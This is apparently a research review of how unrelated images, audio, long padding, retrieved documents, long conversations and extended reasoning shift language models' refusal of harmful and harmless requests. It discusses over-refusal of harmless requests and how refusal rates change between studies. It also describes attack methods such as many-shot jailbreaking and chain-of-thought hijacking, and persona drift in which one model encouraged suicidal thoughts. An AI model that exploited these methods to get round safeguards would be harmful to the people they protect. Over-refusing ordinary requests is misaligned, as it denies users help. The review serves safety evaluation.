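Because users are more likely to attach photographs than blank images, Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with one everyday photograph for every request, and again with twenty photographs in rotation. Across the 22 settings, the shift from the blank image had a correlation of 0.97 with the shift from the single photograph and 0.93 with the shift from the twenty photographs. The average size of the shift was also almost the same, at 0.42 for the blank image and 0.43 for both photograph tests.

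For a few models, the effect depended on which image was used. GLM-4.6V-Flash with reasoning off refused 79.8% of harmful requests without an image and 77.1% with the blank image, but only 61.5% with the twenty photographs. A test using only the blank image would have missed most of that drop. The blank image had the larger effect on MiMo-VL-7B with reasoning off, where refusals of harmful requests fell from 93.9% to 69.6% with the blank image and to 87.5% with the single photograph. At least one kind of image clearly moved the threshold in 20 of the 22 settings.

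In a second run, Zhang and colleagues varied the size and number of blank images in 17 settings, 15 of which had shown a clear shift. The images took up between 194 and 4,160 tokens. Across those 15 settings, they tested 54 combinations of setting and image input, and none reversed the shift. Twelve settings allowed an image smaller than the standard one, and in 11 of them the smaller image produced at least 77% of the standard image's shift.

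More image input sometimes had more effect. For Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct, one standard image lowered c by 0.63, while four small images totaling about as many tokens lowered it by 1.24. In 6 of the 15 settings, the largest amount of image input had a clearly different effect from the smallest. Shrinking attachments would therefore do little to remove the shift in most of these models, though limiting the number per request might help in some.

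An ordinary image can affect whether a model refuses a request, even without the pixel tuning that other researchers have used to make models comply with harmful requests.

### Text of the same length

In most models, filler text of the same length as an image does not have the same effect. Of the 15 settings with a clear shift in the second run, the filler moved the threshold far less than the image in 9 and in the opposite direction in 2. In GLM-4.6V-Flash with reasoning on, the image raised c by 0.56, making the model more lenient, while the filler lowered c by 0.41, making it stricter.

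In the other four settings, the filler did about as much as the image or more:

| Setting | Change in c with image | Change in c with filler before the request |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.65 | −0.85 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, reasoning on | −0.17 | −0.36 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, reasoning off | +0.25 | +0.29 |
| MiMo-VL-7B, reasoning off | +0.86 | +0.73 |

Zhang and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of the image from that of the added length in these four settings. The filler in the table came before the request, and the image came after it. When they moved the filler to the image's position, the image had a clearly larger effect than the filler in Gemma-3-12B and in InternVL3.5-8B with reasoning off. Added length in that position could still fully explain the results for MiMo-VL-7B with reasoning off, where filler raised c by 0.91, and for InternVL3.5-8B with reasoning on, where it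 lowered c by 0.48.

Muse-Glimmer-30B and Qwen3-VL-32B also had clear shifts, but the second run didn't include them. In the first run, neutral text that didn't match the image's length lowered c by 0.22 and 0.37 respectively, more than the image did. Their small shifts are therefore weak evidence for an effect specific to images.

### Does refusal depend mainly on the text?

In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had earlier tested ten open vision-language models and reached seemingly the opposite conclusion, that refusal "depends primarily on the text query, not the image". Zhang and colleagues call this conclusion incorrect, but the two sets of results conflict less than that suggests.

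Li and colleagues tested ten models on 472 harmful requests, each presented alone and with seven kinds of image, including a white image, random noise, an ordinary photograph and a harmful picture. They kept a request only if at least eight of the models refused it as plain text, so the average refusal rate without an image had to be at least 80%. It was 92.6%. The filter also removed many borderline requests, for which an irrelevant image seems most likely to change whether a model refuses. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit and restrict their conclusion to requests that most models refuse.

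When the refusal rate is already high, an increase in strictness barely raises it. Under the signal detection model, lowering the refusal threshold by 0.5 raises a rate of 50% to 69%, but a rate of 97% only to 99.1%.

Several models appear in both studies, so their results can be compared directly. Each cell gives the percentage of requests the model refused when they were sent alone and then with a blank image.

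| Model | Harmful, Li and colleagues | Harmful, Zhang and colleagues | Harmless, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 → 95.6 | 90.1 → 96.8 | 40.0 → 74.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 → 98.5 | 96.9 → 98.5 | 50.3 → 77.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8 → 97.0 | 97.1 → 97.9 | 40.6 → 42.5 |

For Qwen3-VL-8B, the two studies' results are almost identical on harmful requests, where the image adds about 1.5 points. The large change is in harmless requests that sound risky, which Li and colleagues did not use. The ceiling explains nearly all of the apparent disagreement for this model.

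It explains less about models that become more lenient, because a rate of 97% can still fall a long way. A shift as large as the one in MiMo-VL-7B with reasoning off would lower it to about 85%, which would be easy to notice. But Li and colleagues did not test MiMo, LLaVA, Pixtral or the Thinking edition of Qwen3-VL-8B. Of the seven settings that became more lenient, only one used a model they tested, InternVL3.5-8B, and its shift was the smallest of the seven. The choice of models therefore accounts for much of the remaining difference.

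In their results, a blank image still raised refusals of harmful requests by 10 points in Qwen3-VL-2B and 3.7 points in Gemma-4-31B, and lowered them by 5.5 points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 7.4 points in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. With 472 requests, chance alone would not usually produce changes this large. But the average refusal rate across all ten models barely changed, from 92.6% to 92.5%, because the rises and falls canceled out.

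How the judges defined refusal may also matter. Li and colleagues used a judge that counted a warning or a vague non-answer as a refusal, and counted an answer as compliance only if it contained substantive harmful content. This makes their measure closer to actual harm but less sensitive to a model that moves from a flat refusal to a cautious reply.

Li and colleagues also paired images with ordinary harmless requests. An unrelated everyday photograph raised the refusal rate in all ten models, including from 6.1% to 37.1% in Qwen3-VL-2B and from 1.8% to 19.2% in Gemma-4-31B. A harmful picture produced a slightly lower rate than the ordinary photograph in Gemma-4-31B, at 17.4%, so what the picture showed can't have been the main cause there. Blank images had a much smaller effect on these requests than photographs did, which differs from what Zhang and colleagues found. One possible reason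 is that the photographs confused the models and the judge counted some of the confused replies as refusals.

In both studies, refusals depended primarily on the text rather than the image. In all 22 settings that Zhang and colleagues tested, the gap between refusals of harmful and harmless requests was larger than the change that the blank image made to either rate. In LLaVA-1.5 Clean, for example, the gap was 41 points and the image's largest effect was 32.5. The image still matters, especially for requests near the border between harmless and harmful.

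### Hosted models

Hosted models are harder to study because the company may add filters and can change the model at any time. Early results were mixed. In *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) found that adding a blank image raised the share of harmful requests in their test set that Google's Gemini Pro Vision answered from zero to nearly a quarter. OpenAI's GPT-4V gave slightly fewer harmful answers with the image than without it.

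In a more recent control experiment, Chen and colleagues tested five models, including the hosted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o rarely gave harmful answers, and adding an unrelated harmless image did not make them more common. Only GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking gave harmful answers more often with the image. This open model also refused less with a blank image in tests by Li and colleagues.

This is reasonable evidence that an ordinary picture does not seriously weaken the safeguards of GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.5. It can't rule out a rise in refusals, because the experiment used no harmless requests and the models already gave almost no harmful answers. The result may not hold for newer hosted models, because neighbouring versions of the same open model behave so differently.

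### Silence and noise

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2024) ran the closest audio equivalent of the blank-image experiments in *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*. They sent 350 harmful questions as text to four open audio models (Qwen-Audio, Qwen2-Audio and two sizes of SALMONN). They sent each question either alone or with 2 to 14 seconds of silence or random noise.

Random noise substantially affected all four models, while silence mainly affected the two Qwen models. Qwen-Audio changed the most, and the share of questions it answered harmfully differed by up to 32.58% (presumably percentage points) from the share without audio. The effect also varied with clip length.

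Several features of the experiment make these figures hard to compare with the image results. Yang and colleagues asked each question five times and counted it as answered if any of the five answers was harmful. If the attempts were independent and each had a probability p of producing a harmful answer, the counted share would be

1 − (1 − p)⁵

A rise in p from 5% to 10% would then raise the counted share from 23% to 41%, so a modest change in behaviour can look large.

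This part of the study had no harmless requests to test whether the models had become more lenient overall. The two Qwen models provide better evidence about refusal than the SALMONN models because they do refuse requests. Yang and colleagues found that the SALMONN models tried to answer almost everything and often produced irrelevant text, which the judge did not count as harmful. A rise in their harmful answers could therefore mean that they stayed on the subject more often.

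Later work confirms that irrelevant sound can change how newer models handle text, but it measures accuracy instead of refusal. In *When Silence Matters*, Li, Lin and Lee (2025) gave six open audio models written questions in arithmetic, science and general knowledge, and added five seconds of silence, quiet noise or everyday sounds such as rainfall. Accuracy dropped only a little, but many individual answers changed.

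Qwen2.5-Omni-3B solved 79.15% of the arithmetic problems both with and without a silent audio clip, yet 10.2% of its answers switched between right and wrong. Since accuracy stayed the same, about half of those switches must have gone each way. Replacing the silence with noise switched only 5.7% of the answers, so adding a clip mattered more than whether it was silence or noise. The blank-image experiments had similar results.

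Longer clips, louder noise and more random sampling made the answers less stable. Larger models were less sensitive than smaller ones of the same design. Telling the model to focus on the useful input gave inconsistent results. Running the model eight times and taking the majority answer worked better. With this method, silence changed 4.3% of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's arithmetic answers, down from 10.2%.

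These results make it plausible that an unrelated image or sound could also switch a model that is close to the border between answering and refusing. They don't show which way the model would switch. Arithmetic errors may come from a general disturbance that doesn't consistently make a model more or less likely to refuse.

Safety evaluations of audio models from 2026 mostly test whether a model still refuses when the user speaks the harmful request, not whether an unrelated sound changes what it refuses. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models on requests in 14 unsafe categories, delivered as synthetic speech, and found that refusal rates differed between speech and text. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) found that models still refused openly harmful requests at high rates when the requests were spoken instead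 of written, and that Google's Gemini models refused the spoken requests more often.

*AOR-Bench* (2026) covers the opposite failure, in which audio models refuse requests that only seem harmful. Adding a written description of the background reduced these refusals, which suggests that the models had underused relevant context. This is a different problem from reacting to irrelevant sound.

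## Do long harmless texts and retrieved documents weaken refusal?

Long harmless text makes some models refuse less and others refuse more, and very long text can leave a model unable to do its task. Retrieved documents have lowered safety in most of the models researchers have tested, but few experiments separate the effect of the documents from the effect of the accompanying instructions.

The filler in the image experiments was at most a few thousand tokens long, yet it moved the refusal threshold in both directions. The largest context windows hold hundreds of times as much. But length doesn't always have a large effect. Fu and colleagues found that models usually stayed safe when a long text contained the harmful request word for word. All this text comes from outside the model, unlike the long reasoning that some models write before they answer.

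### Agents with up to 200,000 tokens of padding

An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps with tools such as web search. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave four agents harmful and harmless tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark with simulated tools, and padded the input with up to 200,000 tokens of other material. AgentHarm's public test set has 44 tasks in categories such as fraud and disinformation. The researchers used the easiest version of each task, which lists the steps and the first tool to call, so that failures would come from the padding rather than the task's difficulty.

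The padding consisted of random tokens, fiction, reference texts related to the task's category, or descriptions of other tasks with an instruction to ignore them. These descriptions don't count as harmless input, because some of the tasks they describe are harmful. The main refusal results come from tests that placed random tokens after the task.

| Model | Refusal of harmful tasks as padding grew | Ability to do harmless tasks |
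|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to about 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% to 10% or 40% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the context limit | Fell by about 10 points |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest padding tried |

The paper gives two inconsistent figures for Grok's refusal rate with 200,000 tokens of padding. The rate is about 10% in the abstract but half its original value in the results section, which would be about 40%. On 44 tasks, those rates correspond to about 4 and 18 refusals. Refusal fell by at least half in either case.

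Even the larger fall in refusals wouldn't mean that Grok did more harm, because its scores on harmful and harmless tasks both collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. Whatever made it fail at the tasks may also have made it stop refusing. DeepSeek's refusals dipped only slightly, but its case is more worrying because its score on harmful tasks rose with up to 50,000 tokens of padding. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that the dip in refusals could be the reason.

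GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals may not reflect greater caution either. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals in long contexts. GPT-4.1-nano refused less often with 800,000 tokens than with 200,000, but it kept getting worse at the tasks. This looks more like confusion than a stricter threshold for refusing.

A simple refusal rate does not show whether an agent refused before or after using tools. For instance, an agent can search for harmful material and then decline to publish it. Such delayed refusals were a small share of the total, but in Grok the share grew as the padding got longer.

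The type and position of the padding affected how well the agents did harmful tasks. GPT-4.1-nano scored highest with fiction, followed by related text, random tokens and other tasks. Random tokens may therefore disrupt a model more than an ordinary document of the same length. For both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok, padding after the task lowered scores faster than padding before it. Hadeliya and colleagues think this is because the model then has to connect its actions to an instruction far back in the input.

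They reached the models through outside services, so they can't rule out that a provider's filter caused some of the refusals.

### Length or harmful content?

In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied many-shot jailbreaking, a known attack in which an attacker fills the context with harmful questions and answers so that the model continues the pattern when the real request arrives. To find out which part of the attack matters, they replaced the harmful examples with harmless questions and answers, a mixture of both, ordinary prose, or meaningless placeholder text. They tested open Llama and Qwen models on 50 harmful requests, with up to 128,000 tokens of this material in the context.

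Harmless examples led to about as many harmful answers as harmful examples did, and to more in the Llama models. Ordinary prose and placeholder text also weakened refusal, and the subject of the harmful examples made little difference. When Kim and colleagues fit different numbers of examples into the same length, the results depended on the length rather than the number. As the text got longer, harmful answers became more common, then less common, then more common again near the models' length limit.

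However, these inputs also contained an instruction that pushed the model to comply. A fair reviewer would reject that instruction, so the inputs fail the first of the four conditions. With a plain, safe instruction, the models mostly resisted, though harmful answers rose near the maximum length. That comparison still used harmful examples as filler. The main experiments never combine a plain instruction with harmless filler, so they don't show whether harmless text weakens refusal by itself.

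The comparison between fillers is still informative because the instruction was the same for all of them. It suggests that length can make another source of pressure more effective, whether or not the added text is harmful. It can't show whether the refusal threshold moved or the models became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, because Kim and colleagues used no harmless requests. They also kept only requests that the models refused when asked alone, so the refusal rate with the plain instruction was almost bound to fall.

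A smaller experiment suggests that safety training is part of the explanation. Before instruction training, Llama-3.1-8B gave more harmful answers after harmful examples but resisted when the examples were harmless. After training, it was more resistant to harmful examples but less resistant to harmless ones. Training a model to resist a long run of harmful examples may therefore not protect it against a long run of harmless ones, though this result comes from a single model.

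### Long documents on the subject of the request

Users usually attach a long document because it relates to their question. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of such cases. Workers searched the web with keywords such as "bribery" and "identity theft", collected documents averaging 5,424 words, and wrote an instruction for each that could lead to an unsafe answer. The benchmark has 1,543 cases, and 16 models responded to each instruction with and without its document.

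Every model scored lower with the documents, but the scoring rule exaggerates the drop. A case with a document counts as safe only if the model responds safely both when the instruction comes first and when it comes last. A case without a document needs only one safe response.

It's possible to work out how much of the drop the rule could cause. Suppose the document has no effect, so the model responds safely to a share s of the cases in each position. The score is lowest if the unsafe responses in the two positions never fall on the same case, and it is then

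2s − 1

The table compares this minimum with the actual scores of five models. All figures are percentages of safe cases.

| Model | Instruction alone | Minimum if documents had no effect | Actual score with documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3.5-sonnet | 94.0 | 88.0 | 76.8 |
| GPT-4o | 73.7 | 47.4 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.2 | 28.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.6 | 53.2 | 19.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2 | 48.4 | 13.4 |

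Ten of the 16 models scored below their minimum, three of them by only about 2 points, so the rule can't account for the whole drop in those ten. It could account for the whole drop in the other six, including GPT-4o mini.

Most of these documents are relevant, though. Some instructions ask the model to summarise or rewrite the document, so the document supplies part of the harmful answer. Lu and colleagues therefore ran a control experiment on 400 cases with four models. Each model received the instruction alone, with random words, with a document from a different category of harm, or with the original document. The three kinds of added text had the same length.

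All four models were least safe with the original document, while random words and unrelated documents had similar effects to each other. Relevance made a large difference for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The safety of the two Llama-3.1 models varied much less across the three kinds of text, which suggests that added text of any kind caused much of their decline.

A second experiment varied the length of the document and kept the most relevant paragraphs at each length. The Llama models became less safe as the text grew. The GPT-4o models became much less safe with the first 500 words but changed little as more text was added.

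One likely reason is that safety training relies mostly on short prompts. A separate project with the same name, *LongSafety* (2024), tested whether training on a mix of short safety examples and long examples of other tasks would fix this. The mix did not make models safe on long inputs, but training on long safety examples did.

### Harmful answers from safe documents

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) usually adds a few short passages to a question instead of one long document. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, with and without five Wikipedia paragraphs retrieved by a standard search method. Eight of the models gave noticeably more unsafe answers with the paragraphs. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and the number of risk categories in which it gave them rose from 7 to all 16.

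An and colleagues checked whether harmful material in Wikipedia could explain the unsafe answers. They had two other models label the retrieved paragraphs, and counted a set of five as unsafe if both models flagged at least one paragraph in it. By this standard, 94.7% of the sets were safe. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers for some of the tested models.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
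|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8 | 6.9 | 34.6 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |

Unsafe documents had a much larger effect per question, but they were rare. For Llama-3-8B, they contributed about 1.7 of the 9.2 percentage points (5.3% × 31.5%), and safe documents accounted for the remaining 7.5.

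A paragraph counted as unsafe only if both labelling models agreed, so some harmful paragraphs were probably labelled safe. These errors are unlikely to explain the whole effect. About a quarter of the sets labelled safe would have to be unsafe to produce a rate of 7.9%, assuming that Llama-3-8B's rate with truly safe documents stayed at 0.3% and that the missed documents were as harmful as the detected ones.

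An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers and found two patterns. Sometimes the model repurposed the document, for example by turning a text about how police track vehicles into advice on evading the police. The document was relevant in these cases because it helped with the answer. In other cases the model drew on what it had learned in training, despite instructions to use only the documents. These cases are closer to a harmless input weakening safeguards, because the document seems to have weakened the model's refusal without supplying the content of the answer.

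The instructions are a possible cause in both cases. The prompt told the model to answer from the documents when they were provided, and used a different instruction when they weren't. Letting the model also use its own knowledge made almost no difference, but every version with documents still presented the request as a task of answering from sources. An and colleagues suspect that the model doesn't treat the request as harmful because this task is too unlike the bare questions used in safety training. They didn't test harmful questions with random documents, a comparison that would have helped separate the effect of the task from that of the documents' subject.

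Gemma-7B seemed safe with documents partly because it was bad at using them, so its low rate is misleading. When An and colleagues gave it harmless questions along with paragraphs that contained the answers, it declined to answer 22.2% of the questions, often because it failed to find the information in the paragraphs. The other models declined fewer than 5%.

### Random documents and documents on the subject

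Indira Saravanan and Fraser included random documents as the missing control. They tested models on 346 harmful questions that can be answered from Wikipedia. They expected documents on the same subject as a question to make models less safe, even if they didn't contain the answer.

All five models gave the fewest harmful answers with random documents, fewer than with no documents, and the most with documents containing the answer. With documents that were on the subject but didn't contain the answer, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B gave harmful answers about as often as without documents, or less often. Phi-4 gave them slightly more often but still very rarely, and only Qwen-2.5-7B gave them clearly more often.

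A related measure is the percentage of harmful questions that each model answered correctly. It isn't a harm rate, but the pattern is similar.

| Model | No documents | Random | On the subject | With the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 2.0 | 8.7 | 74.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 0.3 | 4.3 | 41.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 0.9 | 18.8 | 90.7 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 3.2 | 12.7 | 41.0 |
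| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 2.3 | 17.3 | 82.9 |

Qwen gave more harmful answers when it had documents on the subject, but barely more correct ones. The additional harm seems to have come mostly from general advice rather than from the specific fact the question asked for. In one example about a chemical weapon, Qwen refused outright when it had no documents. With documents on the subject, it noted that they lacked the answer and then supplied steps from its own training. With random documents, it only noted that the answer was missing. Nawal and colleagues saw something similar with web pages that warned against a harmful act.

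The good results with random documents don't prove that refusal stayed intact, because in many replies the models refused for lack of information, as Phi-4 did with the gardening documents.

Such replies may also explain why two studies appear to conflict. Random words seem to have made Llama-3.1-8B less safe in the control experiment by Lu and colleagues, but random documents made the same model safer here. Indira Saravanan and Fraser asked for facts, which a model can easily decline to give when the text doesn't contain them. The other benchmark includes requests to brainstorm, write or play a role, which a model can carry out without finding anything in the text. An and colleagues also used some requests of this kind, such as one for a misleading speech. Neither study tests this explanation directly.

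The two retrieval studies also used different models and judges. Indira Saravanan and Fraser ran their benchmark once, on five fairly small open models, so they can't rule out that larger commercial models behave more like Qwen. Together, the studies give good evidence that retrieval can make a model less safe even when the documents don't contain the harmful answer, and fairly good evidence that the effect depends on the subject of the documents and the model.

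### Agents that search for themselves

In an agent, the model can decide when to search and what to search for. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) compared five small models working alone with agents built on the same models. One type of agent searched Wikipedia and the others searched the web.

Every model refused harmful requests less often when it could search Wikipedia than when it worked alone. Refusal rates fell from 95–98% to 68–86% on one set of requests, and from 75–90% to 57–68% on a harder set. Yu and colleagues describe a steady decline as access widens from Wikipedia to the web, but their figures for harmful requests don't clearly support that. GPT-4o-mini, for example, refused 85% of the first set with Wikipedia and 89% with one of the web agents.

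In tests on one model, Llama-3.2-3B, retrieving a single document lowered refusal considerably, and retrieving ten documents at each of four search steps lowered it only a little further. Better search terms raised the share of relevant documents found from 16.8% to 49.7%, but safety stayed about the same or improved slightly. If the content of the documents were the main cause, finding more relevant ones should have had a larger effect.

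This suggests that the agent's instructions, which tell the model to search, fetch and summarise, weaken refusal. Yu and colleagues suggest that such instructions, or the retrieved text itself, may make the model treat a request as a job to complete rather than something to judge. Separating these explanations would require an experiment that gives the model the agent's instructions without any documents. Telling the model to consider safety before searching and before answering restored some of the lost refusals, but usually not all of them.

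Yu and colleagues also tested 250 harmless requests and found that search didn't make the answers more harmful. That test doesn't show whether the agents also refused fewer harmless requests, so search may have made them less likely to refuse requests in general.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) examines agents that save records of what they learned from completed tasks and retrieve them later. Harmless records sometimes turned a safe response into an unsafe one. A manual review linked this to the form of the records, which describe actions to take. An action that was fine in the original task, such as lighting something, can be dangerous in a later one. These records do contribute to the answer, but the finding suggests another way that material that passes review can push a model towards acting.

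### Long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) contains the clearest statement that long conversations can weaken safeguards. OpenAI acknowledges that safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that, in long ones, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly refer someone to a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI can see how its models behave in real use, which gives the statement weight, but it provides no figures. The example also isn't a harmless conversation followed by an unrelated request, since the person's distress is part of the conversation from the start.

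The subject of a conversation may matter more than its length. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied how three open models move away from their usual character as a helpful assistant. They recorded the models' internal activations while the models answered questions normally and while they played characters such as a ghost or a jester. They then computed

v = (average activation as the assistant) − (average activation across the characters)

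The position of a reply along v measures how closely the model is keeping to its assistant character.

In simulated conversations, the models stayed close to that character when users asked for help with coding, how-to questions or other well-defined tasks. They drifted away when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed them to reflect on their own nature, and greater drift predicted more harmful or bizarre replies. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted steadily and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. When Lu, Gallagher and colleagues kept the activations within their normal range along v, harmful replies became less common, which suggests that the drift helped cause them.

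On this evidence, forty messages about recipes and train times shouldn't draw a model far from its usual character. Their length might still weaken refusal without changing that character.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a new set of long conversations chosen because models were likely to fail on them. The company estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in longer conversations. The main measure in its addendum to the GPT-5 system card, the document that reports the model's safety tests, is whether an answer avoids content that OpenAI's policies forbid. A model that refused everything would score perfectly, so the measure can't show whether long conversations also make a model refuse harmless requests.

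OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported that updates had improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. It doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

These tests also address a somewhat different problem, because they check whether the model uses relevant warning signs in earlier messages to interpret a later request. A model could get better at this and still refuse less after a long, ordinary conversation. Measuring that effect would require testing the same requests with and without such a conversation before them, and none of OpenAI's published figures comes from a test like this.

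Forgetting may contribute to the problem when a model works alone for a long time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. Training one of them to remember better helped it stay within its instructions for longer.

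## Does extra work given alongside a request weaken refusal?

Long reasoning has made several models refuse less often, but researchers have hardly tested whether a harmless second task has the same effect by itself. Suppose someone attaches a logic puzzle to a harmful request. If the model only reads the puzzle, the puzzle is just more irrelevant text. If the model has to solve it, the request competes with a second task. If the model works through the puzzle in writing, pages of reasoning also enter its context window before it answers the request.

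Experiments tend to combine extra reading, extra work and extra reasoning. Hadeliya and colleagues padded an agent's input with descriptions of other tasks but told the agent to ignore them, so they tested only the effect of reading. *Path Drift in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a heavier workload made one open model refuse less often, but the extra tasks also added extra text. An experimenter could isolate the effect of work by having a model read a puzzle in one condition and solve the same puzzle in another, while keeping the amount of written reasoning the same.

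### The length of the reasoning

Many researchers expected written reasoning to make models safer, because a model could use it to check a request against its rules.

In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested that expectation in a pilot experiment with s1-32B, an open reasoning model. They gave it 100 harmful requests under each of three conditions. The model complied with 27% of the requests when they cut its reasoning down to a short placeholder, 51% when its reasoning ran to its natural length, and 80% when the prompt encouraged much longer reasoning. Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 100 requests.

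The pilot doesn't show that distraction weakens refusal, because it added no second task. It also included no harmless requests, so the model may have become more willing to answer everything. The condition with the longest reasoning also changed the prompt, so the added instruction could have had its own effect. A general instruction to reason doesn't always have much effect. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), adding a short cue to think step by step to the prompts of safety-trained models from four families changed their refusals of harmless requests only slightly, and in no consistent direction.

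Zhao and colleagues found that prompts requiring prolonged harmless reasoning made several commercial models from 2025 refuse far less often. But they designed the prompts as attacks, so we can't infer from this result what an ordinary second task would do. Raising a model's reasoning setting is also different from making it reason at length about a puzzle. When Zhao and colleagues ran the attack on GPT-5-mini at three levels of reasoning effort, the results differed by at most 4 requests out of 50.

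The closest later test gives a weaker and more mixed result. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) gave four open models 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones, with reasoning switched on and off. They sampled 32 answers to each prompt in each mode and recorded whether most of them were refusals. Between 70% and 97% of the prompts had the same outcome in both modes. Where the outcome changed, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning mostly moved towards answering, on both harmful and harmless prompts. GPT-OSS-20B moved towards refusing both. This looks like a shift in the refusal threshold whose direction depends on the model, although Ri and colleagues didn't calculate d' or c.

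They also controlled the length of the reasoning by cutting it short or by blocking the marker that ends it. Up to the natural stopping point, more reasoning tended to produce more compliance in the same three models. Beyond that point, compliance changed little, whereas in the pilot the longest reasoning raised it by another 29 points. Qwen3-8B already complied with 86.9% of the harmful prompts, so its compliance had little room to rise, but Phi-4-Reasoning complied with only 47.3% and had much more room. The difference between the two results may come from the models, the prompts (many of which disguised the harmful request) or the instruction that Zhao and colleagues used to lengthen the reasoning.

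One reason why extra length may matter so little is that the model settles on an outcome early. Ri and colleagues stopped the reasoning at various points and sampled eight final answers from each. If a share q of those answers are refusals, their disagreement is

4q(1 − q)

This measure is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. After a fifth of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2, about the value for a constant 95-to-5 split. The reasoning can read as more hesitant than this. In 15% to 34% of the samples, it switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards an answer, but 71% to 92% of those switches had no significant effect on the final answer.

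If the start of the reasoning matters most, a fix should probably act there. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) presents a method that steers the first few steps, and reports fewer harmful answers from six multimodal reasoning models with no loss of mathematical ability. One of its tests uses images with the harmful instruction written in them, which is a different problem from long harmless reasoning. A plain reminder can also make a model refuse more harmless prompts. When Ri and colleagues opened Phi-4-Reasoning's reasoning with a sentence about thinking of safety first, its refusals of harmful prompts rose from 52.7% to 68.1%, but its refusals of harmless ones rose from 38.5% to 71.9%.

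### What the reasoning is about

Reasoning can lower refusal even without distractions. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) switched reasoning on and off in four Qwen3 models and measured harmful answers and accuracy on math problems.

| Model | Harmful answers, reasoning off → on (%) | Maths accuracy, reasoning off → on (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 15.4 → 22.9 | 8.3 → 35.1 |
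| Qwen3-8B | 9.8 → 15.7 | 15.0 → 43.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.6 → 23.1 | 11.7 → 42.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4 → 14.1 | 41.7 → 42.1 |

All four models gave more harmful answers with reasoning on, and three of them became far better at mathematics. Yan and colleagues read the responses and found that long reasoning often focused on how to carry out the instruction, such as how to produce a detailed tutorial, and left out whether the model should do so.

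Their training experiments also suggest that length isn't the main cause. They trained eight models on two sets of worked solutions of similar length. One set contained shortcuts, such as looking for confirmation of a first guess, and the other had the shortcuts edited out. Harmful answers became more common in all eight models after training with the shortcuts, but less common in five of the eight after training without them. These experiments tested what a model learns from training on reasoning, so they are only indirect evidence about the reasoning that precedes a single answer.

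More reasoning improved safety when Fu and colleagues hid a harmful aim in scattered fragments, though they varied reasoning effort in only two of their models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. With 64,000 tokens of text, gpt-oss-120b gave safe responses in 12% of cases at low effort, 40% at medium and 63% at high. With no surrounding text, the figures were 72%, 91% and 92%. A response counted as safe unless it fully carried out the harmful aim, so some safe responses may have given partial help.

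In its written reasoning at low effort, with 16,000 tokens of text, gpt-oss-20b combined the fragments without recognising the result as harmful in 72.7% of cases. At high effort, this happened in 13.0% of cases, and its reasoning was about twelve times as long on average.

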